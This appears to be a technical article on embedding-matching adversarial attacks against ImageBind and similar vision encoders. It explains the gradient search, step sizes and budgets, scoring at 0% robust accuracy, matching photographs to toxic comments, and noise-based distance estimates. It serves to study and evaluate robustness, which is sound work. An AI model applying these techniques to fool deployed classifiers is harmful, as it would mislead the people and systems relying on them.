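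The numbers of steps suggest that the larger step size causes some overshooting. In the three-pixel example, raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.09 cuts the number of steps needed to reach 0.98 from 1,594 to 17, a factor of 94. With the real encoder, the same 90-fold increase cut the number of steps only five- to eightfold, probably because the image moves back and forth along the most sensitive directions while moving slowly along the others. The fluctuations in the published loss curves are consistent with this, and *Unaligning Everything* attributes the peaks to the loss being non-linear.

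By the rule from the example, a step size of 0.09 is stable only where the largest singular value is below about 4.7, the square root of 2/0.09. For a step size of 0.001, the limit is about 45. A tester can estimate the largest singular value at a few start images and choose the step size accordingly, leaving some margin because the value changes during the search. The rule holds for plain gradient descent, which the papers describe, though they do not name an optimiser. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each pixel's gradient, so its first step would move nearly every colour value by the full step size. On a scale from 0 to 1, a step size of 0.09 would mean 23 grey levels, which would be hard to reconcile with invisible changes.

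The reported step counts are examples, not averages over the whole test, so a tester should record the number for each image. Making nine altered versions of each Imagenette photograph, at 3,000 steps each, takes about 360 million forward and backward passes, compared with 13,394 forward passes to measure ordinary accuracy.

### The Jacobian changes during the search

The papers by Salman and colleagues write the gradient with the Jacobian at the start image:

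$$
\nabla L(x)\approx J(x_0)^{T}\,\big(f(x)-z\big)
$$

Backpropagation uses the Jacobian at the current image, so the gradient is exact at every step. The formula gives the same result in the three-pixel example only because that encoder is linear. A reimplementation should therefore use the usual backward pass and treat the formula as an aid to understanding.

The linear picture has some support. Salman, Shams and Liu moved in a straight line from a start image to its altered version and found that the similarity of the embeddings changed roughly linearly. But in the ImageBind study, the singular values at the altered image differed considerably from those at the start image, so the sensitivity near the start image does not describe the whole search.

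An experiment by Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, suggests how much the difference can matter. They altered photographs so that an internal layer of a network responded as it did to another photograph. In one test they searched the network's linear approximation at the start image instead of the network itself. The distance to the target response never fell below 80% of its original value, whereas searching the real network reduced it to 50% or less for all but the earliest layers. This test used a convolutional network and froze more than the formula above does, because it also replaced the current response with a linear prediction. It therefore doesn't show how much a frozen Jacobian alone would harm a search on ImageBind.

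### Image targets and text targets

An advantage of using an image as the target is that at least one possible image is certain to match the target embedding exactly, because a real picture produced it. The only open question is whether an exact match exists near the start image. A text embedding is not guaranteed to have an exact match among all possible images.

CLIP's image and text embeddings do not mix, even though training pulls matching pairs together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that they occupy two completely separate regions, and named the separation the modality gap. For 5,000 images and their captions, the centre of the image embeddings was 0.82 away from the centre of the text embeddings. The mean squared distance between paired embeddings cannot be less than the square of that gap, 0.67. For embeddings of length 1 the squared distance is 2(1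 − cosine), so the average similarity between an image and its own caption can be at most

$$
1-\frac{0.82^2}{2}\approx 0.66
$$

A search that matches a text embedding to a similarity of 0.98 therefore has to move the photograph's embedding well outside the region of ordinary images and into the region of texts. This probably explains much of why text targets took 1.6 times as many steps as image targets at the small step size and 2.7 times as many at the large one. Salman and colleagues do not give this explanation, and the comparison is rough because the searches may have stopped at different similarities. Images matched to texts did not consistently change more than images matched to other images. For ImageNet photographs, the mean PSNR was 47 dB with image targets and either 43 or 47 dB with text targets, depending on the collection of texts.

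Liang and colleagues measured the gap of 0.82 in OpenAI's CLIP, but ImageBind uses an OpenCLIP encoder, so the figure may not carry over exactly. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in many models of this type. Researchers disagree about its cause. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the two encoders' random initial weights, which confine each encoder's embeddings to a different narrow cone, and to contrastive training, which keeps the cones apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and information bias in the training data.

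ImageBind's text branch multiplies its output by the learned scaling factor, so the tester should rescale that output to length 1 before using it as a target. Otherwise the loss can never reach zero, and the gradients grow by the same factor, which changes the effect of a given step size.

### Matching an embedding and changing a label

Embedding matching does more work than a wrong label requires. With ten class names, the label depends only on nine differences between similarity scores, while an exact match has to reproduce all 1,024 numbers of the target, including whatever they encode about the background or the lighting. A tester who only wants to find errors can search on the scores directly, by lowering the lead of the right name *t*_y over its closest rival:

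$$
m(x)=\cos\big(f(x),g(t_y)\big)-\max_{j\neq y}\cos\big(f(x),g(t_j)\big)
$$

The classifier makes an error as soon as *m* falls below zero. In the three-pixel example, suppose the name "parachute" has the embedding (1, 0) and the name "church" has the embedding (0, 1). The label changes once the second number of the image's embedding exceeds the first. The nearest image with a changed label is just over 0.24 from the starting image in Euclidean distance, while an exact match with "church" is 1.03 away.

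The distance at the end of a completed match can therefore be much larger than the distance an image has to move before the classifier mislabels it. In the example, the matching search produces the label "church" after its second step, at a distance of 0.26, and the next thirty steps move the image further away without producing more errors. With little extra work, the program can check the label after every step and save the first mislabelled image, which gives most of the benefit of a search on the scores. The tester can still let the search continue to see how closely the embedding can match the target.

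An upper bound on robust accuracy should come from searches on the scores, because they tend to find errors at smaller distances. A completed match gives stronger evidence about the encoder, because it also affects other uses of the same embedding, such as image search.

### Searching freely or inside a budget

Salman and colleagues searched without a budget. The usual alternative, projected gradient descent (PGD), enforces one throughout. After each step, the program moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget. If δ is the total change so far and ε the budget, the projection for the two common measures is

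$$
L_\infty:\ \delta_i\leftarrow\min\big(\max(\delta_i,-\varepsilon),\,\varepsilon\big) \qquad\qquad L_2:\ \delta\leftarrow\delta\cdot\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\Big)
$$

The program then clips the colour values to the range from 0 to 1. The altered image stays within the budget, because the start image's values are already in that range and clipping only moves the altered values closer to them. With an L∞ budget, many testers also replace the gradient with its sign, so that every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount in each step.

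With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the three-pixel search ends at (0.9, 0.1, 1). The embedding there is (0.9, 0.4), so the classifier still labels the image a parachute. With a budget of ε, the first number of the embedding can fall to 1 − ε and the second can rise to 4ε, so the label changes only when ε exceeds 0.2. The free search stops after moving one pixel by 0.81. A reader could not tell from that distance alone that the classifier withstands a budget of 0.1 but not one of 0.3.

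If a free search ends outside a budget, there may still be mislabelled images inside it. A mislabelled image inside the budget counts as an error no matter how the search found it. Testers who want results for several budgets should run a projected search for each, or at least search again inside a smaller budget when the search in a larger one finds an error.

PGD restricts only the region searched, so it works with either kind of loss. Sabour and colleagues matched embeddings while allowing no colour value to change by more than 10 of the 255 grey levels. For a late layer of their network, CaffeNet, the search reduced the distance to the target to 32% of its original value with a limit of 5 levels, 12% with 10 levels and 5% with 25 levels. Reporting the remaining distance for each limit shows how much the match depends on the size of the change, which an unrestricted search cannot show.

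### Where the method comes from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a gradient search to make deep networks mislabel images. They chose a wrong label *l* for an image *x* and looked for a small change *r* that minimised

$$
c\,\lVert r\rVert+\text{loss}(x+r,\,l) \qquad \text{with all pixels of } x+r \text{ between 0 and 1}
$$

The weight *c* sets the penalty on large changes, and they tried different values of it to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from earlier gradients, instead of plain gradient descent. With this method they found a close, mislabelled version of every image they tried, in every network they studied.

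For the photographs, Szegedy and colleagues report an average change of 0.0065 over 64 examples. If this is the root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1, as in their experiments with handwritten digits, it equals 1.7 grey levels, or a PSNR of about 44 dB. The changes in the 2024 studies are similar in size, at 43 to 49 dB. On the digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes found by search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced the accuracy to 0%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have this weakness too.

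Sabour and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in November 2015, used a second photograph, the guide, as the target instead of a wrong label. They minimised the squared distance between the network's internal responses to the altered image and to the guide. Apart from the factor of ½ and the limit of 10 grey levels, this is the loss that Salman and colleagues used more than eight years later. None of the three 2024 papers cites Sabour and colleagues.

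| Work | What the search minimises | Limit on the change | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Loss for a chosen wrong label | Penalty on large changes | L-BFGS |
| Sabour and colleagues | Squared distance to a guide image's internal response | Usually 10 of 255 grey levels per colour value | L-BFGS with bounds |
| Salman and colleagues | Half the squared distance to a target embedding | None | Gradient descent |

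Sabour and colleagues also got similar results, without using class labels in their search. In a test with 100 random pairs of photographs, CaffeNet never gave the altered image its original label and gave it the guide's label in 95% of cases. On other networks and datasets, that share was between 97% and 100%.

They could also match internal responses in untrained networks with random weights. When the weights were suitably chosen and changes were limited to 10 grey levels, the remaining distance in the late layer was 12%, the same as in the trained network. Salman and colleagues attribute the success of their search on ImageBind to the transformer's Jacobian, but these older networks were not transformers, and some were untrained.

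The method also failed in some cases. For low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow such large changes that traces of the guide became visible. In a network trained further on images sorted by photographic style, searches on the late layer often stopped far from the guide. A tester therefore has to measure the success rate on each encoder rather than assume it will be high.

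### Is embedding matching an adversarial attack?

Salman and colleagues call their procedure "fundamentally different" from an adversarial attack, mainly because the loss contains no classifier. This is true when the target is an image. The search then needs no class names or labels, so it also runs on encoders without a classifier. Salman, Shams and Liu applied it to several image-only transformers, including BEiT and Swin.

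Sabour and colleagues found that images matched to a guide sat among natural images in the network's internal space, while images altered only to change the label did not fit in with their neighbours in this way. In CaffeNet, 71% of matched images had the same three nearest neighbours as their guide, and 95% shared at least two. A defence that looks for unusual embeddings would presumably have more trouble with the matched images.

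Because the gradient descent uses no classifier, Salman and colleagues conclude that any classifier built on the embeddings will give the same output for a matched image as for its target. This is true for an exact match, since equal inputs give equal outputs, but only approximately true at a similarity of 0.98. The remaining distance of 0.2 means that the similarity to a class name can differ by up to 0.2 between the altered image and its target. In the invented parachute example, the right name led its nearest rival by 0.09, so a difference of 0.2 could in principle change the label. This did not happen in the ImageBind test, but another classifier might draw finer distinctions.

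The claim also applies only to classifiers that share the encoder. Sabour and colleagues showed images altered for one network to other networks, which mislabelled 54% of them on average, usually with a label other than the guide's.

The argument fails for text targets. For embeddings of length 1, the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the image and the target text, and the classifier's score for a class name depends on that same similarity. Minimising the distance to that name's embedding is therefore the same as maximising its score. An ordinary attack that aims for a particular label does this too, but also lowers the scores of the competing names. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman and colleagues matched a photograph to each of 68 one-token comments and then had ImageBind choose among the same comments, so the target of each search was also part of the classifier used to measure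 its success.

They also argue that their purpose is different, because they want to describe the embedding space as a whole, while attacks find isolated examples for specific inputs. A different purpose can lead to different analyses, such as their study of the Jacobian, but each of their searches still starts from one photograph and ends at one altered photograph. Earlier work also found more than isolated examples. Szegedy and colleagues reported that many of their altered images also misled networks with other architectures or other training data.

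Researchers have classified the method as an attack for years. Sabour and colleagues called their results adversarial images, and separated "feature adversaries", which imitate an internal response, from "label adversaries", which only change the label. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists their method among the attacks, as an altered form of the L-BFGS search by Szegedy and colleagues. Embedding matching with an image target fits the description of a feature adversary almost exactly. Testers who use it therefore have to meet the field's standards for attacks, which include stating a budget and comparing the search with stronger ones.

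## Scoring the classifier: the ImageBind test

One search shows that the model mislabels one altered photograph. To score ImageBind as a whole, Salman and colleagues ran the search from every photograph in Imagenette towards every wrong class, then had the model label the results.

### Ten targets for 13,394 photographs

With nine wrong classes for each of the 13,394 photographs, the test needs 120,546 searches. It has three steps:

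1. For each class, the researchers take as the target the embedding of the real photograph closest to the class average.
2. From each photograph they run nine searches, one towards the target of each other class.
3. The unmodified model labels every altered photograph by comparing it with the ten class names.

Every search towards "tench" therefore has the same target point, whatever photograph it starts from. The test uses only ten target points, with about 12,000 searches for each.

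A central photograph is a favourable target because the model is likely to give it the right label by a wide margin. The model might misclassify a randomly chosen photograph of a church, in which case even a perfect match with it would not produce the label "church".

Each search targets a class other than the photograph's own, so the model makes an error whenever a search produces its target label. The score therefore depends entirely on how often the searches succeed.

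### The outcome on Imagenette

Salman and colleagues report that they matched all 120,546 targets with changes they could not see, and that the model labelled every altered photograph as the class it had been matched to. The resulting score, which they call the model's systematic accuracy, was 0%, compared with 99.38% on the unaltered photographs.

The paper prints the model's probabilities for 90 altered images, made from one photograph of each class. The lowest probability for a target class was 0.99976, for a photograph of a church altered to match "cassette player". Nearly all of the remaining 0.00024 went to "church".

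With a softmax scaling factor of 100, the target class needs only a small lead in similarity to be that probable:

$$
\frac{1}{100}\,\ln\frac{0.99976}{0.00024}\approx 0.083
$$

This is slightly less than the lead of 0.09 that the right name had in the invented parachute example.

The printed probabilities also show that the starting photograph matters little once the match is close. When "church" was the target, the model's second choice was "French horn" in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, which started from a parachute, it was "parachute". The classifier received nearly the same embedding each time, so the 120,546 labels reveal little about how it divides up the embedding space. They mainly show that small pixel changes can move the image encoder's output from any of these photographs to any of the ten points.

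There are three ways to score these searches, and they give the same result here only because every search succeeded. The last column shows what the scores would be if a quarter of the searches had failed and left the correct label in place.

| Score | Counted over | ImageBind result | If a quarter of searches failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that produced the target label | 120,546 searches | 100% | 75% |
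| Altered photographs with the right label | 120,546 altered photographs | 0% | 25% |
| Photographs with no mislabelled version | 13,394 photographs | 0% | between 0% and 25% |

The bottom row is the upper bound on robust accuracy. It would be 25% if the same quarter of the photographs resisted all nine searches, and 0.25⁹, or about 0.0004%, if the failures were independent. A tester should therefore report which score a percentage refers to and how many searches each photograph received.

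### Other photographs and another model

Salman and colleagues repeated the test on three more sets of photographs. One was Imagewang, which adds ten breeds of dog. For the other two, they took subsets of ten randomly chosen classes from each of two large public collections, MS-COCO and Open Images.

| Photographs | Classes | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on altered versions | Lowest target probability in the printed cases |
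|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 99.38% | 0% | 0.99976 (90 cases) |
| Imagewang | 20 | 75.37% | 0% | none printed |
| MS-COCO | 10 | 62.9% | 0% | 0.906 (9 cases) |
| Open Images | 10 | 68.88% | 0% | 0.670 (9 cases) |

The repeats suggest that the result does not depend on Imagenette's easy classes. They also show that ordinary accuracy did not predict the score on altered images, which was 0% at four quite different levels of ordinary accuracy.

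The margins were smaller on the harder sets. In the closest Open Images case, the target class received 0.670 and another class 0.327. That class was also wrong, so the image would have counted as an error either way.

A model with low ordinary accuracy may mislabel the target photographs themselves, which rarely happens with Imagenette. If the model labels the central photograph of a bus as "truck", a photograph of a truck altered to match it perfectly would keep its correct label. A score of 0% implies that this never happened, but a tester should check the label of every target photograph before starting.

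There is less evidence for other models. The paper gives one example with CLIPSeg, a model that uses text or image prompts to mark out parts of a picture. All nine altered versions of one photograph got the target label, but in one case the target's probability was only 0.514, against 0.459 for the photograph's own class. With a scaling factor of 100, that is a difference in similarity of about 0.001. In two other cases the photograph's own class still had probabilities of 13% and 19%. The method clearly works on CLIPSeg to some extent, but nine alterations of one photograph are too few to establish a success rate.

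### Short texts as targets

In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman and colleagues used toxic comments as targets: 68 with one token, 332 with two and 592 with three. They report a 100% success rate for each length.

A match counted as successful if ImageBind picked the search's target text from a list. In the example with the 68 one-token comments, which started from a photograph of a strawberry, ImageBind picked the intended comment every time. Random guessing would have been right 1.5% of the time.

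This criterion differs from the one in the Imagenette test because none of the comments in the list describes a strawberry, so there is no correct answer. The 100% measures how reliably the search can make the model select a chosen text, and does not imply an accuracy of 0%.

The criterion also depends on how different the texts are. When a match stops 11.5 degrees from its target (a similarity of 0.98), any text more than 23 degrees from the target must be further from the image than the target is, so the model is certain to pick the target over it. An angle of 23 degrees corresponds to a similarity of

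$$
2\times 0.98^2-1\approx 0.92
$$

Two comments with a similarity above 0.92 could be confused even when an image matches its target comment this closely. Salman and colleagues therefore limit their claim to distinguishable texts. In their data, the similarities between pairs of comments did not overlap with those between matched images and their target comments.

The paper does not state how many photographs the three success rates cover. If the strawberry was the only one, the 992 comments would show that the encoder can reach many texts from one photograph, but not that it can do so from every photograph.

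### Reading a score of 0%

The 0% is a worst-case score because a photograph fails if ImageBind misclassifies any one of its nine versions. The search also selected each version because it misleads the model. Judging by the fixed test set, ImageBind would misclassify about 0.6% of ordinary pictures of these ten kinds of object. Girdhar and colleagues describe ImageBind as a research prototype that is not ready for real-world applications.

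Robust accuracy is informative only alongside ordinary accuracy. On ten classes of similar size, a program that always answers "church" would have a robust accuracy of about 10%, because changing the pixels cannot change its answer. This is higher than ImageBind's 0%, but the program would be useless for labelling photographs, so the 0% does not mean that ImageBind is worse than guessing.

As a worst-case result, however, the 0% is unusually conclusive. The upper bound on robust accuracy is already zero, so a stronger search could not change the score and could only find errors closer to the original photographs. Robust accuracy on these photographs is exactly 0% for any budget large enough to include the altered versions, although the size of that budget cannot be determined from the published averages.

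Sampling error hardly matters either. If a share *p* of similar photographs could resist all nine searches, the chance of finding none among *n* independent photographs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$
p\approx\frac{3}{n}=\frac{3}{13{,}394}\approx 0.022\%
$$

At most about 1 in 4,500 photographs of the same kind would then be expected to resist. The calculation uses the number of photographs (13,394) rather than the number of searches (120,546), because the nine searches from each photograph are not independent.

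The searches also found all nine wrong labels for each photograph, although one would have been enough for a score of 0%. An attacker could therefore have chosen which wrong label the model gave, at least among these ten classes. Many attacks only cause an error, without controlling which wrong label the model gives.

### What "systematic" covers

The test includes every photograph in the set and covers all 90 ordered pairs of an original class and a different target class. The failures are therefore not limited to certain kinds of photograph or to classes that resemble each other.

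The term suggests wider coverage than this. Salman and colleagues explain that an ideal evaluation would draw random images from the distribution an application will encounter, but that they approximate it because the space of images is too large. Embedding matching shows that a mislabelled image exists near each photograph but not how common such images are, so it does not approximate random sampling.

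There are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per colour value, a number with about 362,500 digits. The test covered 120,546 of them, all close to photographs in one collection. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman and colleagues argue that evaluations like theirs are needed to predict how a model behaves across the entire space of images and not just on samples. But the altered photographs are also samples, chosen by a different rule. They refute the claim that the model treats similar-looking images alike, because one counterexample near each photograph is enough to do so, but they don't measure the model's average behaviour over the whole space.

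Because the test uses only ten target points, it also does not show whether a photograph of a parachute can be altered to match the embedding of an unusual church, or of an object outside the ten classes. Salman and colleagues give some examples of such matches, including five street scenes and other views from the web that the model classified as a "speed limit 70" sign, but these examples do not show how often such matches are possible.

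### The cost of the test

The whole test takes about 362 million gradient steps at 3,000 steps per search, and about 3.0 billion at the smallest step size, where each search takes 25,000 steps.

Salman and colleagues used a workstation with two NVIDIA A5000 graphics processors but give no running time, so it is unclear whether the test took days or months. To finish 362 million steps in 30 days, the workstation would have needed to run about 140 steps per second without interruption. At 25,000 steps per search, it would have needed about 1,160 steps per second to finish in the same time. A tester who plans to repeat the work should first measure the speed on a few photographs.

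Most testers can use a smaller design. The last column below gives the largest share of similar photographs that could plausibly resist (95% confidence) if every photograph in the test failed.

| Design | Searches | Steps at 3,000 per search | Upper limit on resistant photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs, nine targets each | 120,546 | 362 million | 0.022% |
| Validation photographs only, nine targets each | 35,325 | 106 million | 0.08% |
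| 1,000 random photographs, nine targets each | 9,000 | 27 million | 0.3% |
| All photographs, stopping after the first error | at least 13,394 | at least 40 million | 0.022% |
| 1,000 random photographs, stopping after the first error | at least 1,000 | at least 3 million | 0.3% |

Stopping after a photograph's first error gives the same robust accuracy as running all nine searches, because further errors do not change the score. However, it does not show all the classes that the classifier can be made to assign to each photograph. Stopping each search as soon as the label changes saves more steps.

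The full design becomes impractical with many classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each photograph would need 999 searches, and 13,394 photographs would take about 40 billion steps. Text targets also require many steps. Matching one photograph to all 992 comments, at 8,000 steps per comment, takes about 8 million steps, so even 100 photographs would need more steps than the whole Imagenette test.

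### Later tests and the lack of a replication

The paper by Salman and colleagues appears to have only one public version, dated 13 February 2024, and no journal or conference version. The researchers promised to put their code on GitHub, but no public repository seems to exist. No independent group appears to have repeated the Imagenette test, so the 0% result rests on one group's account, although anyone could check it on a few photographs using ImageBind's public weights.

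Members of the same group later ran a similar test with a limit on the change to each pixel. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) altered medical images and labeled them using classifiers trained for medical use. The target for each image was a single other image with a different diagnosis.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Matches that produced the target's true label |
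|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 (retinas, five grades of disease) | 81.3% | 5.0–6.0% | 73.9–76.4% |
| RFMiD2020 (retinas, healthy or diseased) | 87.2% | 26.0–27.0% | 73.0–74.0% |
| bloodMNIST | 91.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% |
| dermaMNIST | 74.3% | 51.5% | 73.5% |

In the bottom two rows, the last two columns add up to more than 100%. An image cannot both receive its target's label and keep its own, so these figures cannot all describe the same images. The retina results are consistent, and they show that the success rate can be below 100%.

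Shams and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the classifiers' own errors. An image that matches its target exactly gets the same label as the target, even if that label is wrong. On APTOS2019 the classifier is wrong about 19% of the time, which could explain most of the roughly 25% of matches that failed. On RFMiD2020 its error rate of 13% could explain only about half of the failures. Incomplete matches probably account for much of the rest, since the average similarity to the target was 0.84 on APTOS2019 and 0.77 on RFMiD2020, well below the 0.98 of the typical ImageBind run. Results were almost the same with pixel limits of 0.02 and 0.10, or about 5 and 26 grey levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

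The scoring also differs from that of a test with one search per image, where an image passes if the search fails. The ImageBind test ran nine searches on each photograph, and a photograph failed if any of them succeeded. It also used central targets. Both choices push the score towards zero.

*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence about ImageBind. The study tested ImageBind and two related models, UniBind and LanguageBind, with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on a classifier's output. It used L∞ budgets of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, set in advance, and 2,000 photographs for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The paper reports substantial losses of accuracy on every kind of data tested. At a budget of 2 grey levels, UniBind lost about 95% of its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs.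 The study did not match embeddings or use Imagenette, so it is not a replication, but it makes a severe failure of ImageBind under a small, fixed budget much more credible.

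## Adding random noise to explain and detect the failures

ImageBind labels 99.38% of the Imagenette photographs correctly, yet a small change to any of them can produce an image that the model mislabels. Both results can hold because random changes almost never go in the directions that cause these errors. The share of copies with random noise added that the model mislabels can be used to estimate a photograph's distance to the nearest error, even when the noise moves the photograph more than a hundred times that far. Noise also changes the labels of altered images more easily than those of ordinary photographs, and Salman and colleagues use this difference to detect altered images.

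### The error rate with two class names

Suppose the classifier has to choose between the right name *t*₀ and one wrong name *t*₁. Its choice depends on the margin, the right name's lead in score. With *f* for the image encoder and *g* for the text encoder, the margin is

$$
M(x)=w\cdot f(x) \qquad\qquad w=g(t_0)-g(t_1)
$$

The label is right as long as the margin is positive.

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every colour value. These numbers, listed in η, come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the noise is weak enough, the encoder responds almost linearly, and the Jacobian *J* gives the result:

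$$
f(x+\eta)\approx f(x)+J\eta \qquad\qquad M(x+\eta)\approx M(x)+(J^{T}w)\cdot\eta
$$

The vector *J*ᵀ*w* holds one weight for each colour value, which states how fast the margin changes with that value. A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is also normal. The noisy margin therefore follows a normal distribution with mean *M*(*x*) and standard deviation σ‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖. The model makes an error when the margin falls below zero, which happens with probability

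$$
\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{M(x)}{\sigma\,\lVert J^{T}w\rVert}\right)
$$

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The error rate is 2.3% when the mean margin is two standard deviations above zero, and 0.13% when it is three. With ten class names there are nine margins, one for each wrong name. The overall error rate is at least the largest of the nine separate rates and at most their sum.

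In this derivation, the paper by Salman and colleagues gives the covariance matrix of the noise as σ times the identity matrix. It should be σ² times the identity, because each colour value has a variance of σ². The next formula squares σ correctly, so the error does not affect the result. However, a program that used the printed matrix with σ = 0.3 would generate noise with a standard deviation of √0.3, or about 0.55, instead of 0.3. The paper also swaps the classes in its two-class probability, where the expression printed for *t*₁ is the probability of *t*₀.

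The three-pixel encoder from the worked example illustrates the formula. Its embedding is (*x*₁, 4*x*₂), and the names "parachute" and "church" have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The margin is therefore *x*₁ − 4*x*₂, which is 1 for the start image (1, 0, 1). The margin's weights on the three pixels are (1, −4, 0), a vector of length √17 ≈ 4.12. Noise with σ = 0.1 gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.41, so the error rate is Φ(−2.43), or about 0.8%.

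The shortest way to an error is to move the image in the direction opposite to these weights, which brings the margin to zero after a distance of 1/4.12 ≈ 0.24. Now suppose the image has another 150,525 pixels that, like the third one, do not affect the embedding. The error rate is still 0.8% and the nearest error is still 0.24 away. But the noise also changes the extra pixels, so it typically moves the image by 38.8 instead of 0.17.

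### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The same calculation works for any encoder that responds linearly. The boundary between two labels is then flat, and its distance from the photograph is *d* = *M*(*x*)/‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖. Substituting this into the error rate removes the encoder from the formula:

$$
\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \qquad\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)
$$

A tester can therefore estimate the distance to the nearest error without computing a gradient, by adding noise and counting the errors. Suppose the model misreads 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326,

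$$
d=0.4\times 2.326\approx 0.93 \qquad\qquad \lVert\eta\rVert\approx 0.4\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 155
$$

A typical noisy copy is 167 times as far from the photograph as the nearest error is. A change of 0.93 spread evenly over all the colour values would alter each one by about 0.6 grey levels, less than the typical change in the ImageBind test.

A rough error rate is enough to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. Ten errors in 1,000 noisy copies are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. At σ = 0.4, that range corresponds to a distance between 0.84 and 1.04.

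This relation is older than the ImageBind study. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that, for linear classifiers and others with sufficiently flat boundaries, a random change must be about √*n* times as long as the smallest successful change, where *n* is the number of colour values. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) stated the relation in terms of the error rate, as above. For ImageBind's input, √*n* is 388, and dividing it by 2.326 gives the factor of 167 in the example. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) found the same √*n* scaling for two kinds of random noise and reported that it accurately predicted the behaviour of deep networks.

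The formula shows how rarely a small random change causes an error. In the ImageBind test, the average PSNR of 47 dB corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 1.73. Suppose the nearest error is that far from the photograph. Noise that moves the photograph by the same distance has a σ of 1.73/388, so its error rate is Φ(−388), a decimal with more than 32,000 zeros after the point. No feasible number of random trials would find the error, but a gradient search moves directly toward it.

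A search can still succeed when it is restricted to fewer directions. Fawzi and colleagues also considered searches confined to *m* directions chosen at random. The smallest successful change is then about √(*n*/*m*) times as long as in an unrestricted search. With 1% of the directions, it is about ten times as long, which may still be hard to see. In tests on four convolutional networks, with 1,000 images each, the average length of the change was within 10% of what this formula predicts.

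### Where the flat boundary fails

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. For each photograph, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer to the original photographs than the models' errors on noisy images would suggest.

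The fit is looser for single images. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, noise with σ = 0.05 produced errors about 1.7% of the time. If the boundary were flat, it would be 0.11 away, and the search found an error at 0.12. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 led the model to answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, it would be 0.246 away, and a search for that label found an error at 0.189.

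A search for any wrong label found a much closer error for the panda. At a distance of 0.024, the model labelled the altered image "indri" (a kind of lemur). If the boundary with "indri" were flat, the model would have given that label to 38% of the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues do not report how often the model did so, and the boundary may well bend away from the photograph.

One of their results holds for boundaries of any shape. If a model mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of a photograph, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that a flat boundary keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as possible for a given error rate. In the earlier example, at least half of the noisy copies would be within 0.93 of an error, whatever the boundary's shape. This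 bound applies only to the noisy copies, so the original photograph could be further from any error than they are.

The flat-boundary formula is unreliable in several situations:

- **Several classes meet.** Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices through the boundaries of three classifiers and found them almost flat, except for sharp bends where the boundaries with two different classes met.
- **The model has had adversarial training.** In the tests by Ford and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model trained on altered images deviated most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted. A model for handwritten digits with similar training resisted small changes but handled noise worse than an ordinary model. Its accuracy at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9%.
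- **The noise is strong.** The Jacobian describes the encoder close to the photograph, and noise with σ = 0.4 goes far beyond that. If the program also clips the colour values to the range from 0 to 1, the noise is no longer Gaussian. At σ = 0.4, about 21% of mid-grey values leave that range.

The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the experiments suggest. For purely random noise on an image of ImageBind's size, the proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than 750,000 times its distance from the photograph. Nobody has shown that real networks satisfy this condition. The main support for the formula therefore comes from experiments on convolutional networks, not vision-language transformers.

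### Sensitivity along searched and random directions

For ImageBind itself, the best evidence is the earlier finding that the embedding changes about 100 times as fast along searched directions as along random ones. Salman and colleagues measured this speed by moving the image along a straight line in the direction *u*, a vector of length 1:

$$
L(u)=\max_{\alpha\neq\beta}\frac{\lVert f(x+\beta u)-f(x+\alpha u)\rVert}{|\beta-\alpha|}
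$$

The maximum is taken over small steps α and β on either side of the photograph. As a check, they measured *L* along the Jacobian's singular directions. The results agreed well with the singular values, which supports the linear account close to a photograph.

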